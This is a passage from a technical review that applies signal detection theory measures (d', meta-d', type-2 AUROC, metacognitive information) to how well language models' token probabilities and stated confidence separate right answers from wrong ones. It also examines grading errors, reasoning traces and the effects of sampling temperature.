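The two curves may also have different spreads. A plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), called a z-ROC, is then still a straight line, but its slope is no longer 1. The slope, s, is the spread of the negative reviews' evidence divided by that of the positive reviews'. In this case researchers often replace d' with d_a, which divides the distance between the averages by the root mean square of the two spreads:

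d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

If negative reviews average 0 with a spread of 1, and positive reviews average 1.5 with a spread of 1.25, the slope s is 0.8 and d_a is 1.33. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies s to the hit rate rather than the false-alarm rate, which is correct only if s stands for the inverse of this slope.

With unequal spreads, the log-odds no longer rise in proportion to the evidence, so no single temperature gives the right confidence everywhere. In this example, the odds in favour of "negative" peak at about 9 to 1, at x = −2.67. Below that point those odds shrink, because extreme values in both directions are more common under the wider positive curve.

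A slope other than 1 is weak evidence that the spreads differ, because researchers usually build the z-ROC from confidence ratings. For instance, they might imitate a stricter criterion by counting only high-confidence "positive" labels as positive. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials with a true slope of 0.7. They closely reproduced the data, with a slope of 0.72, using a model with equal spreads in which confidence was less informative after one response than after the other.

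### Judging one's own answers

Labelling the review is a type-1 judgment, and judging whether one's own label is right is a type-2 judgment. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that get high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. Varying the threshold for high confidence traces out a type-2 ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC that papers on language models report.

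In the standard model, confidence is high when x is far enough from the criterion, with a separate cut-off on each side. For d' = 2 and a criterion of zero, Maniscalco and Lau put the cut-offs at −1 and 1, so 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones have high confidence. Moving the cut-offs to −1.5 and 0.76 leaves the share for wrong answers at 14% but lowers the share for right answers to 54%. Confidence then seems to distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well, but only because the observer requires stronger evidence to be confident in one answer than in the other.

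AUROC also depends on how hard the task is. The next table is for an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on all the evidence it used to answer.

| d' | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.73 is therefore the best this kind of observer can achieve when d' is 1.5, but it would be poor when d' is 3. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found the same dependence in language models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9.

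Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, reject computing a type-2 d' by putting the type-2 rates into the formula for d'. The formula assumes two bell curves, but the evidence behind right and wrong answers follows bell curves that the criterion has cut in two. The result also changes when the observer moves its criterion or confidence cut-offs, even though the information available for judging confidence stays the same.

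A type-2 z-ROC slope somewhat below 1 can result from the choice of answer alone. In the standard model with d' = 1.5, equal spreads and a criterion of zero, the type-2 z-ROC is almost straight, with a slope of about 0.85. An answer is wrong only when the evidence falls on the wrong side of zero, and it rarely falls far beyond it, so the size of the evidence varies less among wrong answers (standard deviation 0.48) than among right ones (0.75). Cacioli suggests that slopes below 1 arise because models know some correct answers well and others only barely, which may be so but isn't needed to explain a slope only somewhat below 1. Cacioli's later paper reports a slope above 1 for one model, which is harder to explain as an effect of the choice alone.

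### Meta-d' and where it applies

Maniscalco and Lau designed meta-d' to measure the quality of confidence separately from the difficulty of the task. They take the observed confidence ratings, separately for each of the two responses, and find the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce them. The ideal observer must have the same relative criterion, c/d', as the real one. Because meta-d' is in the same units as d', one can divide it by d'. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as good as the evidence behind the answers allows.

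In one simulation, d' was 2 and the observer rated its confidence from a copy of the evidence with added noise that had a spread of 1. Meta-d' was 1.07, so the ratio of meta-d' to d' was just over a half. Faults other than added noise could produce the same value, and Maniscalco and Lau stress that meta-d' describes performance without explaining it.

In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, the ratio of meta-d' to d' ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so none of the models used all of its evidence when it rated its confidence. The ratio and AUROC can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, which reflected DeepSeek's higher d', but its ratio was lower. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) instead uses meta-d' to compare the scales on which models state their confidence.

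Meta-d' has weaknesses even on two-choice tasks. Barrett and colleagues found it mostly stable when the observer's criteria changed, but unstable in extreme cases. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on human data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. All were valid, but many depended strongly on task performance, and Rahnev concluded that none was perfect.

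Open questions pose a more basic problem, because measuring d' requires two kinds of stimulus and two fixed responses, as with positive and negative reviews. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has neither. A researcher can instead treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence levels as the responses. But then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio stays close to 1 however good or bad the model's confidence is.

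Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later withdrew the model comparisons based on it. The models' ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their z-ROC slopes, so the small departures from 1 reflected unequal spreads. Cacioli adds that Rahnev reaches the same conclusion for tasks with more than two options, which would include ordinary multiple-choice exams.

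### Metacognitive information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that does not need a two-way decision. It is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

metacognitive information = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the confidence is known.

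In Dayan's worked example, a person judged which way a striped patch was tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was correct. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials, where 0.093 bits of uncertainty remained, and on 440 of 578 low-confidence trials, where 0.793 bits remained. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the number of trials, is 0.499 bits, so confidence supplied 0.094 bits of information. In the earlier example of two invented models, model A's constant 90% confidence supplies no information, while model B's confidence removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether its answers are correct.

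Dayan offers two ways to turn this into a measure of efficiency. One divides it by the information an ideal observer with the same d' would supply, much as the meta-d' ratio does. The other divides it by H(correct), which gives the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. For the person in the example, that share is 16%.

Cacioli uses the second version for open questions because the first needs a d'. He shuffles the confidences among the answers many times and subtracts the average result to correct for information that appears by chance. Unlike the meta-d' ratio, however, this version doesn't correct for weak evidence. Dayan's figures show that an ideal observer with a d' of 1 supplies only 0.052 of 0.89 bits, or 6%. A language model with a low score may therefore be making full use of weak evidence. In Cacioli's data, the measure ranked the models in the same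 order as AUROC.

### Human confidence as a balance of evidence

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a single reading of the evidence, so it doesn't explain how long the decision takes. Race models also account for decision time. *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* describes a version based on the work of the psychologist Vickers, in which two counters start at zero. At each moment, the model compares the signals for the two options and adds the difference to the counter for the option with the stronger signal. The first counter to reach a threshold determines the answer.

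The winning counter always stops at the threshold, so confidence depends on how far behind the losing counter is. If the threshold is 10, a loser at 3 gives a balance of evidence of 7, and a loser at 9 gives 1. According to *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, a model of this kind could reproduce people's accuracy, response times and confidence together. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* models confidence as also depending on decision time. People decide faster when the stimulus is strong, which explains why they can be more confident in their errors then.

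A language model's evidence margin resembles this balance because it is also the winning option's lead over its strongest rival. But a model computes the logits for a one-token answer in a fixed sequence of steps, so there is no race and no decision time to use. Models that write out their reasoning do take longer on some questions, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that their answer-token probabilities are heavily saturated because the uncertainty is spread over the preceding reasoning.

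Researchers also dispute whether the balance of evidence explains human confidence. Paz, Insabato and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence through consensus*, argue that experiments on how sensory evidence influences choice and confidence contradict the classic models. They propose that many loosely connected modules each form an estimate, and that confidence depends on how widely these estimates vary. This spread is closer to the agreement among a language model's samples than to its evidence margin.

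### First-order and second-order accounts

In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer, while in a second-order account it comes from the answer and separate but related evidence, much as one person might judge another's decision. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) sets out both accounts for a choice between two options. The second-order version has three main parameters: the noise in the evidence for the answer, the noise in the evidence for confidence, and the correlation between the two. It reduces to the first-order version if the noise levels are equal and the correlation is perfect.

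| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chosen answer | Never below 0.5 | Can fall below 0.5, so errors can be detected |
| Effect of having answered | None | The answer is extra evidence |
| Meta-d' compared with d' | Equal | Lower or higher |

When the evidence for confidence is completely neutral, a first-order observer is 50% confident. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the second-order observer was about 70% confident, because its answers were usually right and its confidence reflected that. The second-order account predicts that people's confidence will separate right from wrong answers better if they rate it after answering rather than before. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment with anagrams that found this, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more. The account also predicts that confidence will be lower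 after answering, but only one of those two experiments clearly showed this.

In an intermediate case, the observer keeps all its original evidence and receives more after answering. This postdecisional account also lets the observer detect its own errors. Under all three accounts, as a stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones, so that pattern cannot be used to tell them apart.

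*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two accounts of a language model's stated confidence. In a first-order account, stated confidence would be a readout of the token log-probabilities that produced the answer. In a second-order account, it would also reflect an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and the model could recognise a likely error after committing to it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* likens the calibrated answer probability to a first-order signal and treats stated confidence as a second-order signal built after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues likewise suggest that the two signals belong to different levels, but deciding between the accounts requires intervening on the activations.

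The rule that first-order confidence never falls below 0.5 assumes two options and an observer that always picks the better-supported one, so it does not apply unchanged to language models. A model that samples its answer can pick Venus on the planet question, and a direct readout of the answer probability would then be 0.12. With four options, even the leading answer can have a probability below 0.5. Low confidence in an answer therefore suggests second-order evaluation only if it is lower than the token probabilities would give.

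### Does the theory fit a model that writes its own answers?

In a hearing experiment, the listener judges a tone played by the experimenter. When a language model answers an open question, its confidence has to track the correctness of an answer it produced itself. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* raises this difference as an objection and replies that the mapping is "functional, not literal". It uses the theory to measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, without assuming that the model works like a human observer. Researchers already apply the theory this way to medical diagnosis, eyewitness identification and trust in automated systems.

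The reply justifies using AUROC and d_a to describe one set of answers, but comparing two sets is riskier. Changing the sampling temperature can change the answers, and therefore both of the curves that d_a compares, whereas the tones stay the same when a listener adopts a stricter criterion. The wrong answers are also not a random sample, since they are ones to which the model assigned high probability. Cacioli found that models separated correct answers from random wrong ones far better than from their own errors.

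The objection is much weaker when the model chooses between two fixed labels, as in Servajean and Servajean's tasks. In those tasks, the sentence comes from outside the model and doesn't depend on the model's answer, so d' and the criterion keep their usual meaning.

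## Measurements of whether internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones

When a language model answers a factual question in a few words, its token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well. They often do much worse when the model reasons at length before answering. Both results depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers and on what else varies with confidence, especially length.

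### Four small models on factual questions

Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* covers 224,000 answers from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven sampling temperatures. The study used sequence log-probability as the measure of confidence. The table gives the corrected results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. The "instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions, which the "base" model lacks.

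| Model | Share right | AUROC | Uncertainty removed | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 30.0% | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.792 | 20.6% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 26.3% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.760 | 15.1% | 1.01 |

The fourth column gives Dayan's metacognitive information as a share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. By this measure, the base model's confidence is 1.98 times as informative as Gemma's. On Natural Questions, all four shares were lower, ranging from 8.5% for Mistral to 15.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

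Mistral's slope of 0.78 means that log-probability varies more among its right answers than among its wrong ones, and the base model's slope of 1.18 means the reverse. The four slopes fall in the same order on Natural Questions, but the individual values are less reliable. Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, reported a slope of 0.78 rather than 1.18 for the base model on the same TriviaQA answers. It sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, while the later paper used eight bins with equal numbers of answers, which probably explains most of the difference.

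Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models, removing 7.9% of the uncertainty for Gemma and 25.6% for the base model. It was most informative on popular culture for three of the models, and Gemma's figure there was 27.5%. Gemma's figure for geography was 8.4%, almost as low as for science, so the ranking of its weakest subjects could easily change with another set of questions.

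These figures show an association between log-probability and correctness, part of which may come from differences in difficulty between questions. They do not show that the models use the signal. Cacioli read the log-probabilities from outside, after each answer, and a signal useful to an observer may have no effect on whether the model hedges or declines to answer. Testing for such an effect requires changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

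### How a scoring error produced a finding

The program that marked the answers largely caused the finding, in the first two versions of Cacioli's paper, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on accuracy and on how informative their confidence was, a correlation of −1.00.

The program accepted an answer if it matched an entry on a list of correct names, or nearly matched one in spelling. It would accept "George Eliot" but could reject "The novel was written by George Eliot". Cacioli compared its marks with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models wrote much longer answers than others. Cacioli had reported in an earlier paper that the program missed about 30% of matches overall, but had assumed that the misses were spread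 evenly and would not affect comparisons.

The third version also accepts any answer that contains a correct name. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%, while the other models gained between 2.7 and 5 points. Mistral's confidence had been the most informative of the four, removing 32.8% of the uncertainty, but it fell to third with 20.6%. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

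Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792, probably because its longer right answers had lower average log-probabilities than its short ones. The program had marked many of these longer answers wrong, so their low confidence looked like successful error detection. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites Santilli and colleagues (2025) for the general result that if the marking and the confidence measure both depend on length, the marker's mistakes make the measure look better at detecting errors than it is.

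The correction is incomplete. In a further check of 630 answers, human judges found that 18.4% of those the new program still rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences between models in the table may therefore be due to marking errors. An overall error rate doesn't show how marking errors vary between models, so researchers need to check an automatic marker separately for each model before comparing models.

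### Numerical precision

Cacioli ran all four models with quantisation, a form of compression that here stores each weight in about five bits instead of sixteen and slightly changes the logits. To test whether this change matters, Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions at both precisions.

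| Subject | Meta-d' ratio, 5-bit | Meta-d' ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The ratio of meta-d' to d' ranks the subjects quite differently at the two precisions, while AUROC ranks them identically. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of ratios, but the figures in the table give −0.20. The change in the ratio is poor evidence that compression altered the model's confidence. The d' values were low, between 0.37 and 0.89, and dividing by a small, uncertain number makes a ratio unstable. Cacioli also later stopped using the ratio for open questions, because they lack the two-way decision it requires.

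The agreement in AUROC is encouraging but less exact than it looks. At 16 bits, the top three subjects are within 0.012 of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. The AUROCs are also well below the 0.833 that the same model reached in the larger study at the same 5-bit precision, probably because the questions, prompts or marking differed.

### Fluent errors

Log-probability measures how likely a model is to write a piece of text, which depends on wording as well as truth. Cacioli tested this with forced decoding, which means feeding a model a fixed answer token by token and recording the probability it gives each one. Cacioli used this method on three of the four models to score the correct answers from TriviaQA's lists, then compared these scores with those of the models' own wrong answers.

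In most conditions, the correct answers scored lower on average than the models' own errors. The sensitivity measure d_a was about 0, so the scores did not usefully separate the two. When Cacioli replaced the models' errors with randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.89 to 0.99.

One reason is that the wording being scored may differ from the wording the model would use. If a model would normally reply "It was Mark Twain" and the researcher feeds it the bare answer "Mark Twain", "Mark" gets a low probability as the first token, which pulls down the average even though the model would give the same answer. Cacioli used the highest-scoring name on each list, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

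Another reason is selection. The model assigned its own wrong answer enough probability to write it, but it may not have learned the correct answer, so a comparison between the two is bound to favour the error. The main study avoids the difference in wording by comparing right and wrong answers that the model wrote itself, which is how its AUROC can be around 0.8 when forced decoding shows almost no separation.

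Cacioli concludes that the models have a genuine signal of truth that the fluency of their errors hides. The random wrong answers support this only weakly, because many may have been off topic. A separate test with 2,000 multiple-choice questions is more convincing, because its wrong options matched the right one in subject and length and the models still chose correctly 80% to 97.5% of the time. The models could therefore reject plausible errors that came from elsewhere, but the errors that matter in practice are the ones a model writes itself.

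### When nearly all the probability goes to one answer

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models, mostly on science and mathematics. In their first experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers took the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Base models spread their probability over several letters, but many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all of it on one letter for almost every question.

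They call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. An overconfident model's probabilities are too high but may still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas a polarised model gives almost the same probability to everything. A polarised model's ECE can still be low, as it was for the invented model A, whose confidence was always 90%.

Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't repair this, because differences between very large margins are mostly noise. A calibration plot isn't enough evidence for that claim, because margins of 10 and 20 both fall in its top bin, and answers with the larger margin could still be more likely to be right. The direct test is to compute the AUROC of the margins using only the answers in that bin. Müller and colleagues used calibration as their criterion and gave the noise argument as their reason for not varying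 the temperature.

Althoubi cites measurements by Bahuguna (2026) in which a model answered each of a set of hard science questions many times. Samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of 20.52, or odds of about 800 million to 1 for the answer given. Samples that agreed with the majority had margins no larger than this. Margins of that size cannot represent the real chance of being right, since the same model gave a different answer on other attempts.

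The second experiment used 685,000 long answers from 12 models. Answers to the hardest science questions averaged 2,400 tokens. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying the confidences of all the tokens gave nearly every long answer a score close to zero. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. On the multiple-choice sets, though, the models judged each of the four options separately, and three of the four options were wrong, so some of this agreement came from rejecting options that were easy to rule out.

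Matta and colleagues found a similar contrast on short factual questions, using a Qwen model that reasons before it answers. Across 1,500 questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.596, compared with 0.825 for agreement among 16 samples.

### Why the answer token says little about a reasoning model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. They usually reach their answer well before the trace ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured this by asking five models for a trial answer at each step, and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. When a model writes its final answer, it may therefore only be copying a conclusion from the trace. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a measure based on log-probability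 was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning.

Suppose a model reaches answer B in 60% of its traces and answer C in the other 40%, and assigns a probability of 0.999 to the answer token at the end of each trace. That probability doesn't reflect the 40% chance that a new trace would reach C.

Reasoning models differ in how much they concentrate probability on one answer. In Müller and colleagues' first experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put almost all their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread theirs more evenly. Müller and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models consider several options in their traces, but they did not test this by changing the training. The Magistral result is also less certain because its traces almost never finished, so the researchers cut them off and added a sentence telling the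 model to choose a letter.

Althoubi made a more controlled comparison, using Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer log-probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. A threshold chosen in one mode could therefore be counterproductive in the other.

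Agreement between traces is a better guide, but wrong answers can also agree. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem coincided 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five sets of problems, even though it also made the models more accurate. Althoubi cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied.

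### Measures that use the whole trace

A researcher can instead compute a confidence for every token in the trace. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced a widely used method, known as DeepConf. At each position it takes the k most likely tokens, with probabilities p_1 to p_k, and computes

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln p_j

This value is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. With k = 3, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. In practice k is often 20.

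The next step is to reduce thousands of these values to one score. According to *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a plain average is not very informative because many tokens are generic and easy to predict in both good and bad traces. The paper therefore averages only the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens. DeepConf offers several scores, including the average over the final part of the trace and the lowest average in any sliding window, which should show where the reasoning was weakest.

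Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that this lowest-window score mostly measures the trace's length. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Mallappa computed AUROC by comparing right and wrong traces only within the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not explain the result.

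| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The reason is partly statistical. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer trace gives it more chances to drift low. Mallappa checked this within single traces. On MATH500, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 as a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the score fell by only 0.15. For an artificial signal with the same pattern of drift but random timing, it fell by 1.10. The score therefore drops with length even if nothing goes wrong in the reasoning. But only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong traces, so Mallappa could have missed a modest signal beyond the effect of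 length there.

Trace length predicts errors only roughly. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily.

Other measures use how the confidence signal changes over a reasoning trace. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded several kinds of uncertainty at each token and summarised each by its early, middle and late averages, its slope and how closely it followed a straight line. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in traces with right answers than in those with wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on these features to predict correctness had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K for five small models. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Each model wrote only one trace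 per question, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise hard questions.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network only on the sequence of token confidences. It separated right from wrong traces better than DeepConf's average over the final part did, and improved when given more of the trace. Some of that improvement may again come from length, because a network given up to 2,048 values can often detect whether the trace began within them. Length is less likely to explain a second test, in which 64-token windows near the end of the trace generally separated right from wrong answers better than earlier windows did. Mallappa also found that wrong traces had more rapid fluctuation from token to token. Length did not explain this signal, but it was small, with an AUROC of about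 0.55 after removing the effect of length.

The evidence is mixed on whether these scores help to choose an answer. Liu and colleagues weighted each trace's vote by their network's score and got more right answers than with a plain majority vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none reliably beat the plain vote. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues had 128 traces per question and trained their network on questions from the same benchmark, while Althoubi had eight traces and tested mostly on benchmarks that were not used to train the learned scores. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

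## Experiments that change the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature makes a language model produce less likely tokens more often, because it enlarges the random noise that sampling adds to the logits. It doesn't change the model's weights, so experiments that vary only the temperature can show which measures of confidence depend on this setting.

### Temperature as a shift in criterion

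Paying listeners for every faint tone they detect moves their criterion but leaves their sensitivity much the same, because the tones have not changed. Cacioli's first study of language models, which preregistered its hypotheses and analyses, tested whether temperature also moves the criterion without changing sensitivity much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Base and Mistral-7B-Instruct each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 answers. The study used sequence log-probability as the evidence variable.

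If temperature worked like a payment, the criterion would move and sensitivity would not. The prediction failed, as the results for TriviaQA show.

| Model | AUROC, T = 0.1 | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, T = 2 | Criterion, T = 0.1 | Criterion, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

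AUROC rose with temperature in all three models while accuracy fell. The base model's accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 59.2% at T = 0.1 to 33.6% at T = 2. Sensitivity (d_a) was higher at T = 2 than at T = 1 in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, although Cacioli had also predicted that it would decline above T = 1. The rise in d_a over the whole range is less certain than the rise in AUROC. It was clear for the base model (1.03 to 1.57), but for Llama-3-Instruct d_a rose only from 1.43 to 1.50, with overlapping confidence intervals.

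The change in the criterion is also hard to interpret, because the models never decided whether an answer was good enough. A criterion calculated from log-probabilities depends on how many answers lie above a cut-off. Hotter sampling produces less probable answers, so the criterion would rise at any fixed cut-off even though the models had not adopted a stricter standard. Mistral's −2.88 may also be the lowest value the method can return, since its confidence interval has no width and Llama-3-Instruct's interval has the same lower limit.

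### How extra errors can raise AUROC

In the earlier planet question, a model gives Mercury a probability of 0.874 and Jupiter 0.002. At T = 0.1 it almost always answers Mercury. At T = 2 it answers Jupiter about 3% of the time. This error is very easy to detect because Jupiter's log-probability, calculated from the original logits, is −6.1, compared with −0.1 for Mercury.

AUROC is an average over the wrong answers: for each one, take the share of right answers with higher confidence. Adding wrong answers that nearly every right answer beats will raise this average. Suppose that, at a low temperature, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with an AUROC of 0.75. At a high temperature, 20 of the right answers, spread evenly over the range of confidence, turn into improbable wrong ones that score below every right answer. The 40 old errors still average 0.75 and the 20 new ones average 1,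 so

AUROC = (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1) / 60 = 0.83

Accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%, and the model is no better at recognising its original errors. The same calculation with the base model's accuracies and its starting AUROC of 0.751 gives 0.847 at T = 2, close to the measured 0.857. The calculation is crude because some new errors will be fairly probable and some old errors will be replaced by less probable ones. Still, it shows that AUROC can rise without the model gaining new knowledge.

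A user gains nothing from this kind of improvement. Filtering by confidence would remove many of the extra errors, but a lower temperature would have kept the correct answers that those errors replaced. Cacioli nevertheless suggests tuning the sampling temperature when an instruction-tuned model's criterion is too lax. A calibration temperature would suit that purpose better because it doesn't change the answers.

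### Before or after division by the temperature

The explanation above assumes that the software calculated log-probabilities before dividing the logits by T. If it calculated them afterwards, Jupiter's log-probability at T = 2 would be −3.4 rather than −6.1. Temperature would then change the confidence assigned to the same answer, and it could change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Cacioli's own explanation, that temperature changes how logits map to probabilities, fits this second possibility better.

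The evidence suggests that the log-probabilities were calculated before the logits were divided by the temperature. The models ran on llama-cpp-python, which has to keep the logits of every token to return log-probabilities, which suggests that it calculates them from the unscaled values. The later paper by Cacioli also supports this. It sorted the log-probabilities from all temperatures into bins with edges set at T = 1. A token with a margin of 1 over a single rival has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.97 at T = 0.3, so calculating after division would have crowded the answers at T = 0.3 into the top bins and made confidence much less informative at that temperature. But for three of the four models, confidence was about as informative at T = 0.3 as at T = 1.

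Other software handles this differently, and the default can change between versions. vLLM is a program that runs language models. According to its *V1 guide*, version 1 returns log-probabilities from before temperature scaling unless the user selects processed values, which is a change from the previous version. Two experiments with the same model, temperature and answer could therefore report different confidences, so a study that varies temperature needs to state which kind of log-probability it recorded.

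### A later analysis finds less change

Cacioli later reanalysed the same answers and those of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using corrected marks and Dayan's metacognitive information. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1, the share of uncertainty about correctness removed by knowing the model's confidence varied by 0.9 percentage points for Mistral, 1.6 for Llama-3-Instruct and 2.7 for Gemma. It varied by 10.3 points for the base model, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

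Part of the difference from the first study is that the later comparison covered a narrower range of temperatures. In the first study, only about a third of each model's rise in AUROC came between T = 0.5 and T = 1. The rest came at temperatures mostly outside the later comparison, including those above 1, where sampling picks improbable tokens most often.

The first study's measure of confidence probably matters more, at least for Mistral. The study sorted answers by log-probability into 20 bins of equal width. If the bins ran from 0 to −5, for example, each would be 0.25 wide, and every answer with an average probability above 0.78 per token would fall in the top one. Answers in the same bin count as ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. There are many ties at low temperatures, where most answers are highly probable, and fewer at higher temperatures, where the answers are more spread out.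 At T = 1, Mistral's AUROC was 0.713 in the first study but 0.855 in the second version of the later paper, which used the same answers and marking program. That gap of 0.142 is about as large as Mistral's entire rise between T = 0.1 and T = 2. For the base model, the two figures were almost identical, at 0.836 and 0.839.

The corrected marks are a third difference. The old program often marked long correct answers wrong, and these tended to have low log-probabilities. If hotter sampling made answers longer, the program would have marked more correct answers wrong at high temperatures, which would have raised AUROC there. Correcting the marks lowered Mistral's AUROC at T = 1 by 0.063, so this kind of effect could be large.

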